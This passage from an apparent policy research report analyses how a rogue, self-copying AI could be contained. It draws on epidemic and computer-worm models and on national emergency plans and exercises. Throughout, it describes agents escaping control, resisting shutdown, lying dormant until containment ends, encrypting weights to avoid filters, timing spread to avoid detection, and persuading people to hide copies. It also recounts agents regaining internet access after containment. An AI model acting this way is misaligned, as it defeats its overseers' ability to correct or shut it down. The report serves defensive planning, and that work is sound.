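Any of these could slow a rogue AI's spread, but none would remove existing copies. People would then have to organise the search for those copies without the internet.

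Vermeer's third option is to build AI tools that fight the rogue system. "Digital vermin" would spread to the same machines and use up their computing power, while "hunter/killer AI" would find rogue copies and delete them. A hunter would have to be capable enough to beat an unrestricted opponent while remaining under human control, and Vermeer is not sure that both are possible. A hunter's main advantage is that people could openly give it whole data centres, while the rogue AI might have to scrounge for computing power on scattered devices.

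Gruetzemacher considers these tools more likely to work than the other two options, though still highly speculative. He would use them mainly to remove a rogue AI after other measures had contained it, because they do not immediately cut off anything it needs.

### Whether weak last resorts favour prevention

Vermeer concludes that if people have no effective response to such a crisis, they must make sure it never happens. This seems right for the crisis he describes, but people could avoid it either by preventing any rogue AI from emerging or by stopping one before it spreads around the world.

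His study cannot show that early response is weak, because he deliberately left out local measures such as segmenting a network or cutting power to a data centre. He says such alternatives are probably critical to an overall strategy. He also thinks that planning with other countries and companies could allow quick local and national responses.

A simple calculation shows why this affects the conclusion. Suppose prevention has a 10% chance of failing, early response stops half of the failures, and last resorts stop 5% of the rest. The chance of a catastrophe is

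0.10 × 0.50 × 0.95 = 4.75%

Halving the chance that prevention fails reduces this to about 2.4%. Improving early response so that it stops three-quarters of failures instead of half has the same effect. Weak last resorts make both improvements more valuable, but that isn't a reason to prefer one over the other.

Early response is far from guaranteed, though. OpenAI took nine days to shut down its agents on its own network, and Colgan and colleagues found serious obstacles even when officials know where the hardware is. Vermeer's conclusion applies fully to an AI that stays hidden until it has spread everywhere, because defenders have no chance to respond early.

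### Why containment has to last until eradication

If defenders lift containment while copies of the AI survive, those copies can start spreading again. Suppose containment reduces 10,000 copies to one, which nobody finds. Once the restrictions end, the population can return to 10,000 after about 13 doublings, which would take about 13 days if it doubles daily or three months if it doubles weekly. The second outbreak may also be harder to stop, because the AI could have learned which measures people used and how it survived them.

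Something similar happened on a small scale at OpenAI before the Hugging Face attack. In early July, after heavy agent activity knocked out an internal service, the company rebuilt it, revoked the agents' credentials and tightened access. OpenAI's timeline lists these repairs on July 8 and shows the agents regaining internet access and rebuilding their message board the same day. OpenAI had closed the routes it knew about, but testing had resumed and the agents found another.

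If the incident was an accident, removing the threat may only require disabling the mechanism that let the systems coordinate. But an adversarial AI may leave dormant copies that could restart later and are hard to detect while inactive. Each day without activity makes defenders more tempted to end an expensive shutdown, though they would see the same inactivity whether the AI was gone or waiting.

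Gruetzemacher suggests bringing systems back in a restricted "safe mode" so that people can check them before allowing normal use. Defenders could also restore services in stages. If they had cut the power to stop an AI, they could disconnect the networks before restoring power, so that any surviving copies could not immediately spread. The surest method is to replace the network and computing hardware, but he doubts anyone would do this unless the damage were close to existential.

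### Preparing people for a shutdown

The longer containment has to last, the more it matters whether people can survive it. Gruetzemacher recommends preparing supplies of food, medicine and power so that leaders can order a severe shutdown without expecting mass deaths. He would probably start with food, because researchers have already studied how to feed people after a global catastrophe, although he says no government has acted on their work. Cold countries may also need to secure their natural gas supply, since losing it in midwinter could be particularly dangerous.

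These preparations could also deter an AI that weighs its chances before acting. Suppose it would have a 90% chance of taking over if nobody ordered a shutdown, and a shutdown would stop it 80% of the time. If it thinks there is only a 10% chance that leaders would give the order, its chance of success is

0.90 × (1 − 0.10 × 0.80) ≈ 83%

If the AI thinks there is a 90% chance that people would go through with the shutdown, its estimate falls to about 25%. The estimate falls because the AI considers the shutdown more likely, not because the shutdown would be more effective. Well-stocked warehouses could be one reason the AI expects people to go through with it.

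Deterrence would not prevent accidents, or stop an AI that expected people to shut it down whatever it did. A hostile system might also respond by hiding for longer, or by attacking the food reserves and shutdown controls first. So the reserves would need to be spread across many places, with records and delivery plans that people could use when the networks were down.

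## What epidemics and computer worms show about replicating AI

Doctors and network engineers have rarely found every case of a disease or computer worm, but they have sometimes ended an outbreak by removing cases faster than new ones appeared. The same arithmetic applies to a population of rogue AI agents that copy themselves, and we can use it to estimate roughly how good detection and shutdown measures would have to be.

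### The reproduction number

The reproduction number, R, is the average number of new cases that each case causes. If R is 2, 100 cases cause 200 more, and those cause 400. If R is 0.5, 100 cases cause 50, those cause 25, and the outbreak dies out. To end an outbreak, defenders only have to stop enough transmissions to bring R below 1.

R₀ is the value of R at the start of an outbreak, when nobody is immune and nobody has responded. If officials then isolate people who fall ill, R becomes

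R = R₀ × [1 − e × (1 − t)]

Here t is the share of spread that happens before anyone detects the case, and e is the fraction of the remaining spread that isolation prevents.

Take a disease with an R₀ of 3 and isolation that is 90% effective. If 10% of spread happens before detection, R is

3 × [1 − 0.9 × 0.9] = 0.57

and the outbreak dies. If half of the spread happens before detection, R is

3 × [1 − 0.9 × 0.5] = 1.65

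and it grows. After ten rounds of spread, 1,000 cases would have become about 4 in the first outbreak and about 150,000 in the second, although isolation works equally well in both. Even perfect isolation would not save the second, since R would still be 1.5.

For rogue AI, hardening lowers R₀, better monitoring lowers t, and the power to shut down rented servers raises e. An improvement in one can make up for weakness in another. In the growing outbreak, hardening that cut R₀ from 3 to 1.8 would bring R just below 1, even if detection got no faster.

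*Modeling Control Strategies of Respiratory Pathogens* simulated outbreaks in a city and found that two fairly weak measures could together control a mildly contagious disease. Isolation had to shorten the infectious period by only 25%, and quarantine had to reach 30% of patients' contacts. According to the same study, a disease's R₀ varies between communities because it depends on how people meet. An AI agent's R₀ would similarly depend on where it was running. The agent might spread well among neglected university servers but die out in a carefully run cloud.

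### Why SARS was easier to control than influenza

The isolation formula comes from Fraser, Riley and colleagues (2004), in *Factors that make an infectious disease outbreak controllable*. They asked why health workers had managed to contain severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS), which killed at least 800 people in 2003, and whether the same methods would work against other diseases. They concluded that the share of spread before symptoms matters about as much to containment as how contagious the disease is.

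The table gives their estimates for four diseases. The last column comes from setting R to 1 in the formula and shows the highest R₀ that 90% effective isolation could control.

| Disease | R₀ | Spread before symptoms | Highest controllable R₀ |
|---|---|---|---|
| SARS | 2 to 4 in Hong Kong | Less than 11% | 5 to 10 |
| Smallpox | 4 to 10 | Up to 20% | 3.6 to 10 |
| Pandemic influenza | Uncertain, but below 21 | 30% to 50% | 1.8 to 2.7 |
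| HIV | Above 1, up to about 5 | More than 80% | 1 to 1.2 |

SARS patients carried the most virus five to ten days after they fell ill, so hospitals had some time to isolate them before they became most infectious. People with influenza spread much of their virus before they know they are ill. People with HIV can feel well for years, so isolating the sick would have done far less to stop HIV than smallpox, even though HIV spreads less easily.

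Delays after the first symptoms count too. If a patient stays at work for two days with a fever, t includes the spread during those days. Fraser and colleagues note that hospital admission in Hong Kong became faster as the epidemic went on, but patients still waited at least two days. OpenAI's alarm in June 2026 was like a first symptom. The company saw it, but the agents carried on for more than three weeks.

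When too much spread happens before symptoms, officials can trace a patient's contacts and quarantine them before they fall ill. Fraser and colleagues found that when isolation was more than 90% effective, good tracing could cut transmission further, by up to a factor of four. They predicted that isolation and tracing together would control smallpox, but probably not influenza. *The Effectiveness of Contact Tracing in Emerging Epidemics* (Klinkenberg, Fraser and Heesterbeek, 2006) has the same results for both diseases, from a model that also allowed for delays in tracing.

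Investigators could trace an AI through server logs that show where it sent its weights. A transfer of 100 gigabytes leaves a better record than an infection passing from one person to another. But investigators would have to read the logs before the new copy sent the weights elsewhere, and an agent with control of a server might delete its logs.

Nobody knows t for a rogue AI, but suppose each copy makes three more at a steady pace over 30 days, then runs out of money and stops. Suppose also that shutdowns are 90% effective. If defenders find copies after three days, t is 10%, as low as for SARS, and R is 0.57. If they take ten days, the median time that organisations need to detect an intrusion, t is 33%, as high as for influenza, and R is 1.2. The outbreak would start to shrink if detection took less than about eight days.

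Investigators could improve on such guesses early in a real outbreak. For a new disease, Fraser and colleagues recommend estimating R₀ and t from the first few hundred cases. For AI, investigators could likewise record when each copy arrived, when somebody noticed it and how many others it had made by then. Their estimate of t would be too low if they never found the best-hidden copies.

### Why people could eradicate smallpox

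Health workers contained SARS without eradicating its source. Close relatives of the virus still live in bats, and one of them could infect people again. Smallpox is the only human disease ever eradicated. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977, and the World Health Organization declared the disease eradicated in 1980.

Smallpox was an unusually good target for eradication. Most people who caught it developed a distinctive rash, so health workers could find cases by showing villagers a picture. No other species carried the virus, so it could not survive once people stopped catching it. The vaccine protected people for years, and the virus never evolved to evade it.

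In ring vaccination, health workers found each patient and vaccinated the people around that patient, so that they could stop the virus from spreading without vaccinating everyone. This worked partly because the vaccine could still protect someone a few days after exposure.

Rogue AI differs most from smallpox in its reservoirs. If rogue agents run a model with public weights, thousands of people already have the same file for legitimate reasons, so even if defenders deleted every rogue agent, somebody could start another the next day. An escaped private model might have a much smaller reservoir at first, perhaps a few rented disks, which is another reason to act while there are few copies.

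The analogy to disease symptoms holds only partly. A running model occupies expensive chips and uses electricity, and the owner of the chips can notice both, but a stored copy shows neither sign.

A software patch is the closest thing to a vaccine, though a capable agent can look for another flaw. Owners can also undo the patch by accident, for example by restoring an old backup.

Ring vaccination, which protects the contacts of each known case, may have the best counterpart among defenses against rogue AI. A rogue agent's next victims are often machines on the same network or machines for which it already holds passwords. Defenders who find the stolen passwords can cancel them and check every machine they open, without having to fix every machine on the internet. The method works less well against an agent that can attack any machine it finds online, because defenders can't narrow down its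 next targets. If the agent needs scarce chips, though, defenders could concentrate on the owners of those chips.

Eradicating a rogue AI would require removing every recoverable copy. Smallpox would not count as eradicated by that standard, because laboratories in the United States and Russia still keep the virus. In 1978, a year after the last natural case, a medical photographer died after catching smallpox at a university in Birmingham, England, where a laboratory was studying it. People accept the remaining stocks because a virus cannot leave a freezer on its own. A stored model cannot start itself either, but a small program or a sympathetic person could start it.

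### Slammer and the time people need to react

Computer worms are a closer precedent than diseases because they spread over the same networks a rogue AI would use. Slammer, also called Sapphire, began attacking Microsoft database software on January 25, 2003, and was the fastest worm recorded up to that time.

Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) estimated in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* that the number of infected machines doubled about every 8.5 seconds during the first minute. At that rate, one infected machine would become 75,000 in under two and a half minutes. But growth slowed after about three minutes because the worm's own traffic had clogged the networks. The worm still reached most vulnerable machines within ten minutes and infected at least 75,000 in all.

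Slammer spread fast because it was tiny. The whole program was 376 bytes, about as long as a short paragraph of text, so it fitted into a single packet of data. An infected machine sent these packets to random addresses without waiting for replies.

The Slammer worm had no instructions to damage anything, but its traffic disrupted flights and cash machines. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reports that the worm also disabled data-entry terminals at an emergency call centre in Bellevue, Washington. Many network operators began blocking it within an hour, which was relatively easy because little important traffic needed the channel it used. Blocking relieved the networks but did not limit the spread, because almost every vulnerable machine was already infected. Months before the outbreak, Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw that Slammer exploited.

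Some of the same researchers had calculated how fast defenders would need to be. Moore, Shannon and colleagues, in *Internet Quarantine*, a paper published in 2003, simulated a worm modelled on Code Red, which had infected almost 360,000 machines in 14 hours in 2001. Each infected machine in the simulation tried ten random addresses a second. There are 2³², or about 4.3 billion, possible addresses, so it would find a vulnerable machine about once every

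2³² / (10 × 360,000) ≈ 1,200 seconds

or 20 minutes. If defenders block each infected machine within 20 minutes, it infects fewer than one other on average, and R stays below 1. The simulation gave the same limit.

That method, address blacklisting, requires defenders to identify every infected machine separately. Content filtering, which recognises the worm itself in network traffic, gives them more time because one sample is enough to block all copies. With filtering, defenders in the simulation had about two hours to hold the worm to 1% of vulnerable machines. Against a worm ten times as fast, limiting infections to 10% left them 3 minutes with blacklisting and 18 minutes with filtering. For a worm 100 times as fast, even filtering had to start within about two minutes.

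These figures assume that everyone takes part. In a more realistic simulation, only the 100 best-connected networks filtered their traffic. They covered 99.7% of the routes between networks, but however quickly they reacted, the worm ten times as fast as Code Red still reached 18% of vulnerable machines through the remaining routes.

Containment also depended on which networks took part. Filtering at the edges of half of all customer networks, more than 5,000 of them, could not hold even the original Code Red to 10%. Filtering at the 100 largest carriers worked much better because most traffic passes through them. The big cloud companies might be in a similar position for rogue AI. An agreement among a few of them could do more than one among thousands of small firms, although it would not cover agents running on private hardware.

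Filtering depends on all copies looking alike. If a worm rewrites itself each time it spreads, defenders need a new description for every copy, and filtering becomes no better than blacklisting. An AI agent could easily rewrite its programs and instructions. It would be harder to disguise the weights by altering them without damaging the model, but the agent could hide their contents by encrypting them before a transfer. Defenders might then have to recognize the transfer by its size.

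The 20-minute limit has a more general form. If a copy takes an average of T days to make another, and survives for an average of D days before defenders remove it, then

R ≈ D / T

In Palisade's demonstration, the chain gained a machine about every 54 minutes. A copy that worked at that pace and survived for ten days would make more than 260 others. But Palisade had supplied the addresses of vulnerable servers. If finding each new server took two weeks, R would be about 0.7 and the outbreak would shrink. So ordinary security practice might contain a slow replicator, as long as people removed each copy when they found it, but it would not contain a fast one.

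Using the median detection time of ten days can understate R, because the formula uses the mean. If nine in ten copies last ten days and the rest last 200, the median is still ten days, but the mean is 29 and R rises to about 2.

### Worms that outlived the response

Defenders had much more time against Conficker than against Slammer. Conficker appeared in November 2008, about a month after Microsoft released a patch for the flaw it exploited. Roughly 30% of Windows computers still lacked the patch in January 2009, and the worm infected millions of them. Its author could control the infected machines remotely as a botnet.

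Every day, each machine infected with the Conficker worm generated a list of 250 internet names and tried to contact them for instructions. The worm's author needed to register only one of those names to send instructions. Microsoft, researchers, antivirus companies and the organisations that manage internet names formed the Conficker Working Group to register or block all 250 first. According to the Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a review produced for the US Department of Homeland Security, the worm's author responded with a new version that would generate 50,000 names a day. The working group had less than three weeks to arrange for more than 100 countries to block them.

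The group largely succeeded and kept the author from taking control of most of the botnet. The work was demanding because defenders had to block every name every day. Small errors on two days in March 2009 let the author update part of the botnet. ICANN (2010), which coordinates internet names, described nearly a year of such containment. The Rendon Group's interviewees recommended treating similar efforts as a long battle from the start, partly to avoid exhausting the volunteers.

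Cleaning the infected machines went much worse, and the Rendon Group reports that the working group considered this its biggest failure. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) found nearly a million machines still infected six years after defenders had cut them off from Conficker's author. Several countries had set up national centres to help people clean their computers, but these had no visible effect on how fast the worm disappeared. It seemed to disappear more slowly than people replaced their Windows XP computers.

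Asghari and colleagues suggest that some internet providers may have thought a disarmed worm was not worth cleaning up. If so, successful containment made eradication less likely. The machines left infected remained vulnerable to other attackers, and some were also part of the GameoverZeus botnet.

Conficker is evidence that defenders can contain a worm for years without eradicating it. But containment worked because the infected machines needed instructions from a person, so defenders could disarm millions of them by blocking one channel. A rogue agent that runs its own model can decide what to do without contacting anyone. Agents that rent their model from a company are more like the machines Conficker infected, because the company can cut off their access to the model that makes their decisions.

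Mozi, a botnet of home routers and video recorders, more closely resembles an AI population with no central control. Each infected device stores the program and passes it on directly. In late 2023, either its creators or the Chinese authorities sent out an update that removed the infection. *MoZombie* (Mohammed, Smaragdakis and Griffioen) nevertheless counted an average of about 12,500 infected devices a day in 2025, compared with about 17,000 in an earlier study of 2022. The program was still spreading through old flaws, apparently without anyone maintaining it. A simple program could keep spreading this way because enough devices were never repaired.

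In January 2021, police from several countries seized the servers of Emotet, a botnet that criminals used to deliver other malicious programs. In April, they used the botnet's own update system to remove the program from infected machines. But people who could rebuild Emotet were still free, and that November another botnet, TrickBot, began installing a new version on computers it already controlled. Something similar could happen if defenders removed one group of rogue AI agents but left another that could restore it.

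These cases suggest that removing the last copies takes sustained work and funding after the public has lost interest. None of them shows that eradication is impossible.

### Why an AI would spread more slowly than a worm

The difference between computer worms and AI models that most helps defenders is size. A machine with a 100-megabit-per-second connection could send more than 30,000 copies of the Slammer worm every second. Over the same connection, sending one copy of the 119-gigabyte model in Palisade's experiment would take more than two and a half hours, and sending a 10-terabyte model would take more than nine days.

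Places with suitable chips usually have faster connections, which shorten these times. At 10 gigabits a second, the smaller model would transfer in about a minute and a half. Bandwidth therefore restricts spread through homes and small offices much more than spread between data centres.

Hardware also slows the spread of a large model. Slammer could run on any machine with the flawed database software, but most of the computers that a worm might infect couldn't run a large model and would be useful to it only for storing files or launching attacks.

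Scarcity alone might not protect the remaining machines. If only 20,000 suitable servers were vulnerable, a program trying ten random addresses a second would need about six hours to find one. At Slammer's average early rate of 4,000 a second, it would need less than a minute. Moore and colleagues warned in 2003 that fast worms put small groups of machines at risk that had previously seemed too rare to attack. The program would still need time to transfer and install the model, and to break into servers that do not share one simple flaw.

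Competition for chips would slow growth further. Copies of the Slammer worm eventually slowed one another's spread by competing for bandwidth. Rogue agents would compete for chips with one another and with paying customers, who complain when their machines slow down.

These limits do not apply to agents that copy only their instructions and rent the models they run on. Such agents could spread almost as quickly as a worm until model providers closed their accounts.

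### Why an AI would be harder to remove

Slammer's author made mistakes in the code that chose random addresses, so each copy could reach only part of the internet, and no copy could correct them. Conficker improved only when its author released a new version, which took weeks or months. A capable AI could notice that an attack was failing and try another the same day. Copies could also try different methods and share which ones worked.

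This makes R₀ and e less stable than they are for a disease. Suppose defenders measure R at 0.57 during the first week and conclude that the outbreak is shrinking. If the agents then learn to evade half of the shutdowns that would have caught them, e falls from 0.9 to 0.45 and R rises to about 1.8. New variants of a virus cause a similar problem for epidemiologists, but the agents, unlike a virus, can study the response and plan around it.

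An AI could also increase t on purpose, for example by copying itself only when network traffic is heavy, or by behaving like an ordinary customer until it has made several copies. But an agent that waits for safe moments usually makes fewer copies. If caution halves R₀ from 3 to 1.5 and raises t from 10% to 50%, R is about 0.83, so the outbreak still shrinks. If caution raises t to 80%, R is about 1.2 and the outbreak grows. Better monitoring can therefore help even when it detects nothing, because agents trying to avoid it have to spread more slowly.

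People might also protect the AI. Gruetzemacher warns that a contained system could resist removal by deceiving or persuading people. Someone who relied on an agent or felt sorry for it might hide a copy, whereas people with smallpox wanted to be rid of the virus.

The most serious difference is that copies of a rogue AI could choose to lie dormant until the response ends. Some viruses, including HIV, lie dormant in the body, but they cannot choose to wait out a quarantine. Moore and colleagues worried about dormancy even in Slammer, a simple worm. If it had stopped sending traffic after ten minutes, they thought, people would have needed hours or days to identify the attack and might never have found many of the infected machines.

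With dormant copies, an R below 1 no longer guarantees that an outbreak ends. If m copies wake up during each round of spread, the number of active copies settles at about

m / (1 − R)

With ten awakenings per round and an R of 0.57, there would be about 23 active copies at any time. If R rose to 0.95, there would be 200. Defenders could hold the population at a low level for years, but they would have to keep paying for the monitoring and shutdowns that keep R down. Societies could probably live with 23 copies that steal money to rent servers, as they live with Mozi, but 23 would be far too many if any one of them could arrange the release of a pathogen.

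## National emergency plans for loss of control

Someone has to order shutdowns in time to contain a rogue AI. An on-call engineer may be able to make that decision if the agents run inside one company, but it will probably fall to governments once copies are running at several companies or in several countries.

Suppose a developer discovers that one of its models has copied itself to cloud companies in three countries. A minister has to decide whether this is an emergency. Somebody has to order the cloud companies to suspend accounts, and the companies have to know that the order is genuine and lawful. Officials also have to call the other two governments and the developer, which knows the model best. Days later, when the copies seem to be gone, somebody has to decide whether customers can have their machines back.

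An emergency plan answers these questions beforehand and names a person and a deputy for each decision. Without a plan, officials would spend the first hours of a short response window working out who is in charge.

### Choosing a trigger

In a RAND study commissioned by the UK government, Somani and colleagues found no clear threshold for starting an emergency response. They recommend that governments and developers agree on criteria for detecting a loss of control, and that developers write escalation protocols and practise them regularly.

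Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), by Charlotte Stix and colleagues, offers a scale that such a threshold could use. They reviewed 130 works, extracted 12 scenarios, and compared them by how much harm each would do and how hard it would be to interrupt. This gave them three degrees of loss of control:

- **Deviation:** The harm is too small to reach the economic threshold that US authorities use for national-level events.
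- **Bounded loss of control:** The damage is great and containment is difficult, but still possible.
- **Strict loss of control:** Humanity becomes extinct.

These categories would help lawmakers, who might otherwise write the same rules for a malfunctioning chatbot and a national disaster. They are less useful for early warning. An agent that has quietly copied itself to ten servers has done almost no harm yet, so officials who went by the damage so far would call it a deviation, even though there would be about 10,000 copies ten days later if the number doubled every day.

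The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* also ranks incidents by severity. At its Level 5, corrective measures no longer work and there are few options for containment, so a government would need to act before an incident reached that level.

A plan could instead use events as triggers. Officials might declare an emergency when a dangerous model's weights leave the company, or when an agent reappears after someone shuts it down. Either event can happen before there is much damage.

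Officials will usually have to act before they are sure. Let p be the probability that an alarm is real, H the harm that a measure would prevent if it is, and C the cost of the measure. On average, the measure is worth taking when

p × H > C

Suppose that pausing one company's agents for a day costs $2 million and would prevent $1 billion of harm. Officials should order the pause if they think the chance that the alarm is real is above 0.2%. If a national network shutdown costs $10 billion and would prevent $40 billion of harm, they need to be more than 25% sure. A plan therefore needs several triggers, with cheaper measures requiring weaker evidence. The harm prevented is the least certain of these numbers, since nobody knows how much harm a new rogue system would do or how well the measure would work.

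### The first 48 hours

*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) contains an early proposal for the United States. In its main scenario, a company uses its AI to automate AI research, making the research ten times faster. Within a few days to a few months, the AI is far more intelligent than the best human scientists, and the company loses control of it.

Wasil and colleagues think the government should intervene before this acceleration is complete. In the first 48 hours after detecting the warning signs, it would halt development of the system, secure the weights and call a meeting of AI and national security experts. They expect the government would then probably nationalise AI development and seek an agreement with China.

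They want the government to interview researchers at the top three to five developers regularly, perhaps every month, so that it notices the danger in time. They also recommend inspectors who work inside the companies, as inspectors do at nuclear plants, and a hotline whose staff can recognise an AI emergency. In their scenario, worried employees don't know whom to call.

The inspectors and the hotline seem more useful than the interviews. If research is going ten times faster than usual, a company makes about ten months of ordinary progress between monthly interviews. Even during the 48-hour initial response, it could do 20 days of ordinary research, so development probably has to halt before the experts meet.

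Wasil and colleagues are much less hopeful about stolen weights. They argue that the government would have few options once another country had a copy, so most preparation for this case should go into preventing the theft. Their plan is strongest while the dangerous system is still in one place and officials know where to send people.

Officials also need the legal authority to make the company stop if it refuses, and they need to know about that authority before the 48 hours begin.

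### Deciding when the emergency is over

Plans tend to give more detail on declaring an emergency than on ending one, although ending it too early could undo the response. A plan could require a set number of days without signs of rogue AI activity before normal service resumes.

Suppose officials think there is a 50% chance that a copy has survived, and that a surviving copy would have a 5% chance of revealing itself on any given day. After 30 days with no sign of a copy, the chance that one has survived falls to about 18%, and after 60 days to about 4%.

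Days without detected activity are good evidence that a rogue AI system is gone only if a surviving copy would reveal itself by accident. They are almost no evidence against a dormant copy, so for an adversarial system, a national emergency plan should also require active searches.

### Missing powers in Britain

In September 2025 the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, published a report on the powers a government would need in an AI crisis. Whittaker's *Preparing for AI Emergencies* summarises the report's conclusion that the British government lacks the powers to intervene in such a crisis and relies heavily on voluntary commitments from companies. The think tank wants a law that would let ministers demand information from AI companies, direct their actions and restrict access to their models during a crisis. Companies would also have to report serious incidents.

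Britain already has a general emergency law, the Civil Contingencies Act 2004. According to *The Amber Book*, the government's guide to managing crises, ministers can make temporary regulations under the act in the most serious emergencies, when existing law is not enough. The guide describes this as a last resort that local planners should not count on. Governments have almost never used the powers.

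Ministers could perhaps use the act against a rogue AI, but they would have to draft regulations while the AI was spreading. Tommy Shaffer Shane, who wrote the think tank's report, told TIME that a government relying on laws from 20 or 50 years ago might pull its levers and find them "not really attached to anything" when it needed to act within hours.

New powers would also have limits. Most leading developers are American, and an order to restrict a model in Britain would not stop copies running elsewhere. Such an order would be more useful against a British cloud company hosting a copy.

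In February 2026, a Cabinet Office minister said that the science department's separate AI risk register already covers loss-of-control scenarios (Jarvis, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*). The minister was answering a question about whether the next National Risk Register would include them. The national register treats AI as a chronic risk, meaning a long-term challenge. That classification suits gradual dependence on AI better than an AI system's escape, which would be as sudden as a flood.

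A House of Lords Library briefing for a debate in January 2026 noted that Britain had no law specific to AI. In September the government's update on its AI plans still listed no bill on the most powerful models. The Cabinet Office's *Civil Contingencies Act (2004) Post-Implementation Review* schedules another review of the act for 2027, which may be the next chance to change general emergency law.

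### RAND's Robot Insurgency exercises

In *Infinite Potential*, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) used a role-playing exercise to learn what leaders would need in a crisis. They ran a scenario called Robot Insurgency four times, starting in spring 2025. The 50 players took the roles of senior officials advising the US president, in groups of 11 to 14. Each run lasted two hours and needed no preparation.

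In the first turn, a cyberattack has hit vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, similar attacks are under way around the world, and nobody knows who is responsible. By the second turn, a week later, investigators have found that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack. The agents are now spreading worldwide and taking over factories.

Players in all four runs focused mainly on attributing the attack during the first turn. Those who suspected China regarded it as an act of war and wanted to deter or pre-empt Chinese action elsewhere, for example around Taiwan. Those who suspected terrorists wanted a broad coalition, preferably including China. Those who suspected a rogue AI wanted China's immediate help to lock down networks. These responses conflicted, since the United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking for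 its close cooperation.

A wrong guess about who was behind an attack could do lasting damage. If the US president moved ships towards Taiwan and learned a week later that no government was behind the attack, Chinese leaders would have little reason to open their networks to American investigators.

The players found some measures that made sense whoever the attacker was. These included strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised, and preparing to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. A plan could authorise these measures immediately and delay those that depend on the attacker's identity until investigators know more.

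The players wanted to disconnect the most vulnerable infrastructure but had no list of it, so they used the government's general list of critical sectors instead. They also doubted that the government could shut down selected machines, since private companies run them and many come from abroad. One group pointed out that the AI would probably have compromised the phone networks that officials needed to organise the response.

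In the two runs that discussed the public's role, players disagreed about what to ask of civilians. Some wanted them to help, perhaps by destroying dangerous machines. Others feared that people would smash equipment the response depended on. It would be much better to have this argument before a crisis, because people with a delivery robot outside their door won't wait for officials to decide what they should do.

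### The exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France

*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three similar exercises that RAND Europe developed with AISI and Mila, a Canadian research institute. In each country, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members.

In their crisis, criminals were misusing FlowGPT, a fictional model whose developer had government backing, for large-scale cyberattacks. In the second turn, another developer released an equally capable model with public weights and few safeguards. The government had some influence over FlowGPT's developer but none over people running the new model.

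Without an agreed threshold, the officials spent time debating whether they faced a national crisis or an unusually bad month of cybercrime. They had no independent way to judge how dangerous FlowGPT was, so they had to rely on its developer, which had an interest in playing down the risk. Acting against the developer would have meant admitting that the government had backed the wrong company. International negotiations were too slow to help.

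All of these problems would probably be worse with a rogue AI. Police understand criminals' motives, but officials facing a rogue AI might take even longer to work out what kind of problem they had.

### What role-play can show

Exercises like these are good at exposing gaps. If experienced participants ask for a list of vulnerable infrastructure and nobody has one, the government should probably write one. But an exercise can't show how likely the crisis is, or whether a measure would work against a real AI, because the organisers decide what the AI does.

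The organisers' choices also influenced the findings. Smith and colleagues wrote a scenario in which the government struggles to identify the attacker, so players unsurprisingly wanted better attribution. The finding that their preferred responses conflicted came from the players themselves. Many also thought an effective response might be nearly impossible by the second turn, when the agents in the scenario had already spread across the world. They might have been more hopeful if the exercise had begun with three copies on rented servers.

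The players were not a representative sample of the people who would make these decisions. Of the 50 players, 33 were analysts from RAND or elsewhere and 17 were current or former officials, 11 of whom played in the fourth run. People in a two-hour game also don't face angry voters or exhausted staff.

The further runs RAND plans could produce stronger evidence. Some players might get a tool that quickly identifies the attacker, or better-protected infrastructure. If groups with the tool made clearly different decisions from groups without it, that would help governments decide what to pay for.

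### Plans in China and the United States

China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents, alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases, as needing mass monitoring and prevention, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026).

In September 2025, the committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards published more detailed guidelines. They sort incidents involving generative AI into ten categories and four levels of severity. They also give companies advice for each of four stages, from prevention and early warning to rescue and recovery, and recommend automatic monitoring of a model's inputs and outputs.

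It is unclear how much this would help against a rogue AI. Zhang and colleagues find that China's current rules mainly address harmful content and ordinary security problems, and that measures to reduce catastrophic risk during development remain underdeveloped. Monitoring a company's own service would also miss copies of the AI running outside it. Lee and Hedlin point out in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, an October 2026 opinion article, that several ministries and agencies share oversight of AI. China's government has wide authority over its technology companies, but in an emergency these bodies would still have to agree on who was in charge.

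The United States appears less prepared. Players in the Robot Insurgency exercises thought the country lacked both the thinking and the capabilities needed for a plan to find and shut down compromised systems. Colgan and colleagues concluded that officials could not lawfully cut a data centre's power fast enough.

The federal government may also be slow to hear about an incident. Lee and Hedlin write that no federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities, and that bills to change this have stalled in Congress. In September 2026 leading companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI). The accord commits the companies to finding and fixing safety problems, but it doesn't set a deadline for reporting these problems or require companies to tell regulators about them.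 The administration's Super Intelligence Force is working on a reporting system, but the force isn't a regulator and can't enforce such a system.

Money is another constraint. The main federal centre for testing AI has a budget of $15 million a year, while Britain's AISI has almost $90 million. A government that can't test models itself will depend on what the developer tells it, as the European officials did.

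### Reporting deadlines

Zhang and colleagues describe the deadlines that California, New York and the European Union have set for developers to report incidents. The last two columns of the table show how much a population of replicating agents would grow before each deadline.

| Rule | Incident | Deadline | Growth if copies double weekly | Growth if copies double daily |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 1.1 times | 2 times |
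| EU code of practice | Serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 1.2 times | 4 times |
| New York's RAISE Act | Safety incidents | 72 hours | 1.3 times | 8 times |
| EU code of practice | Serious cybersecurity breaches | 5 days | 1.6 times | 32 times |

California's law took effect in January 2026, and New York's takes effect in January 2027. The EU code is voluntary, but companies that don't follow it must show in another way that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code also has graduated deadlines for other kinds of harm.

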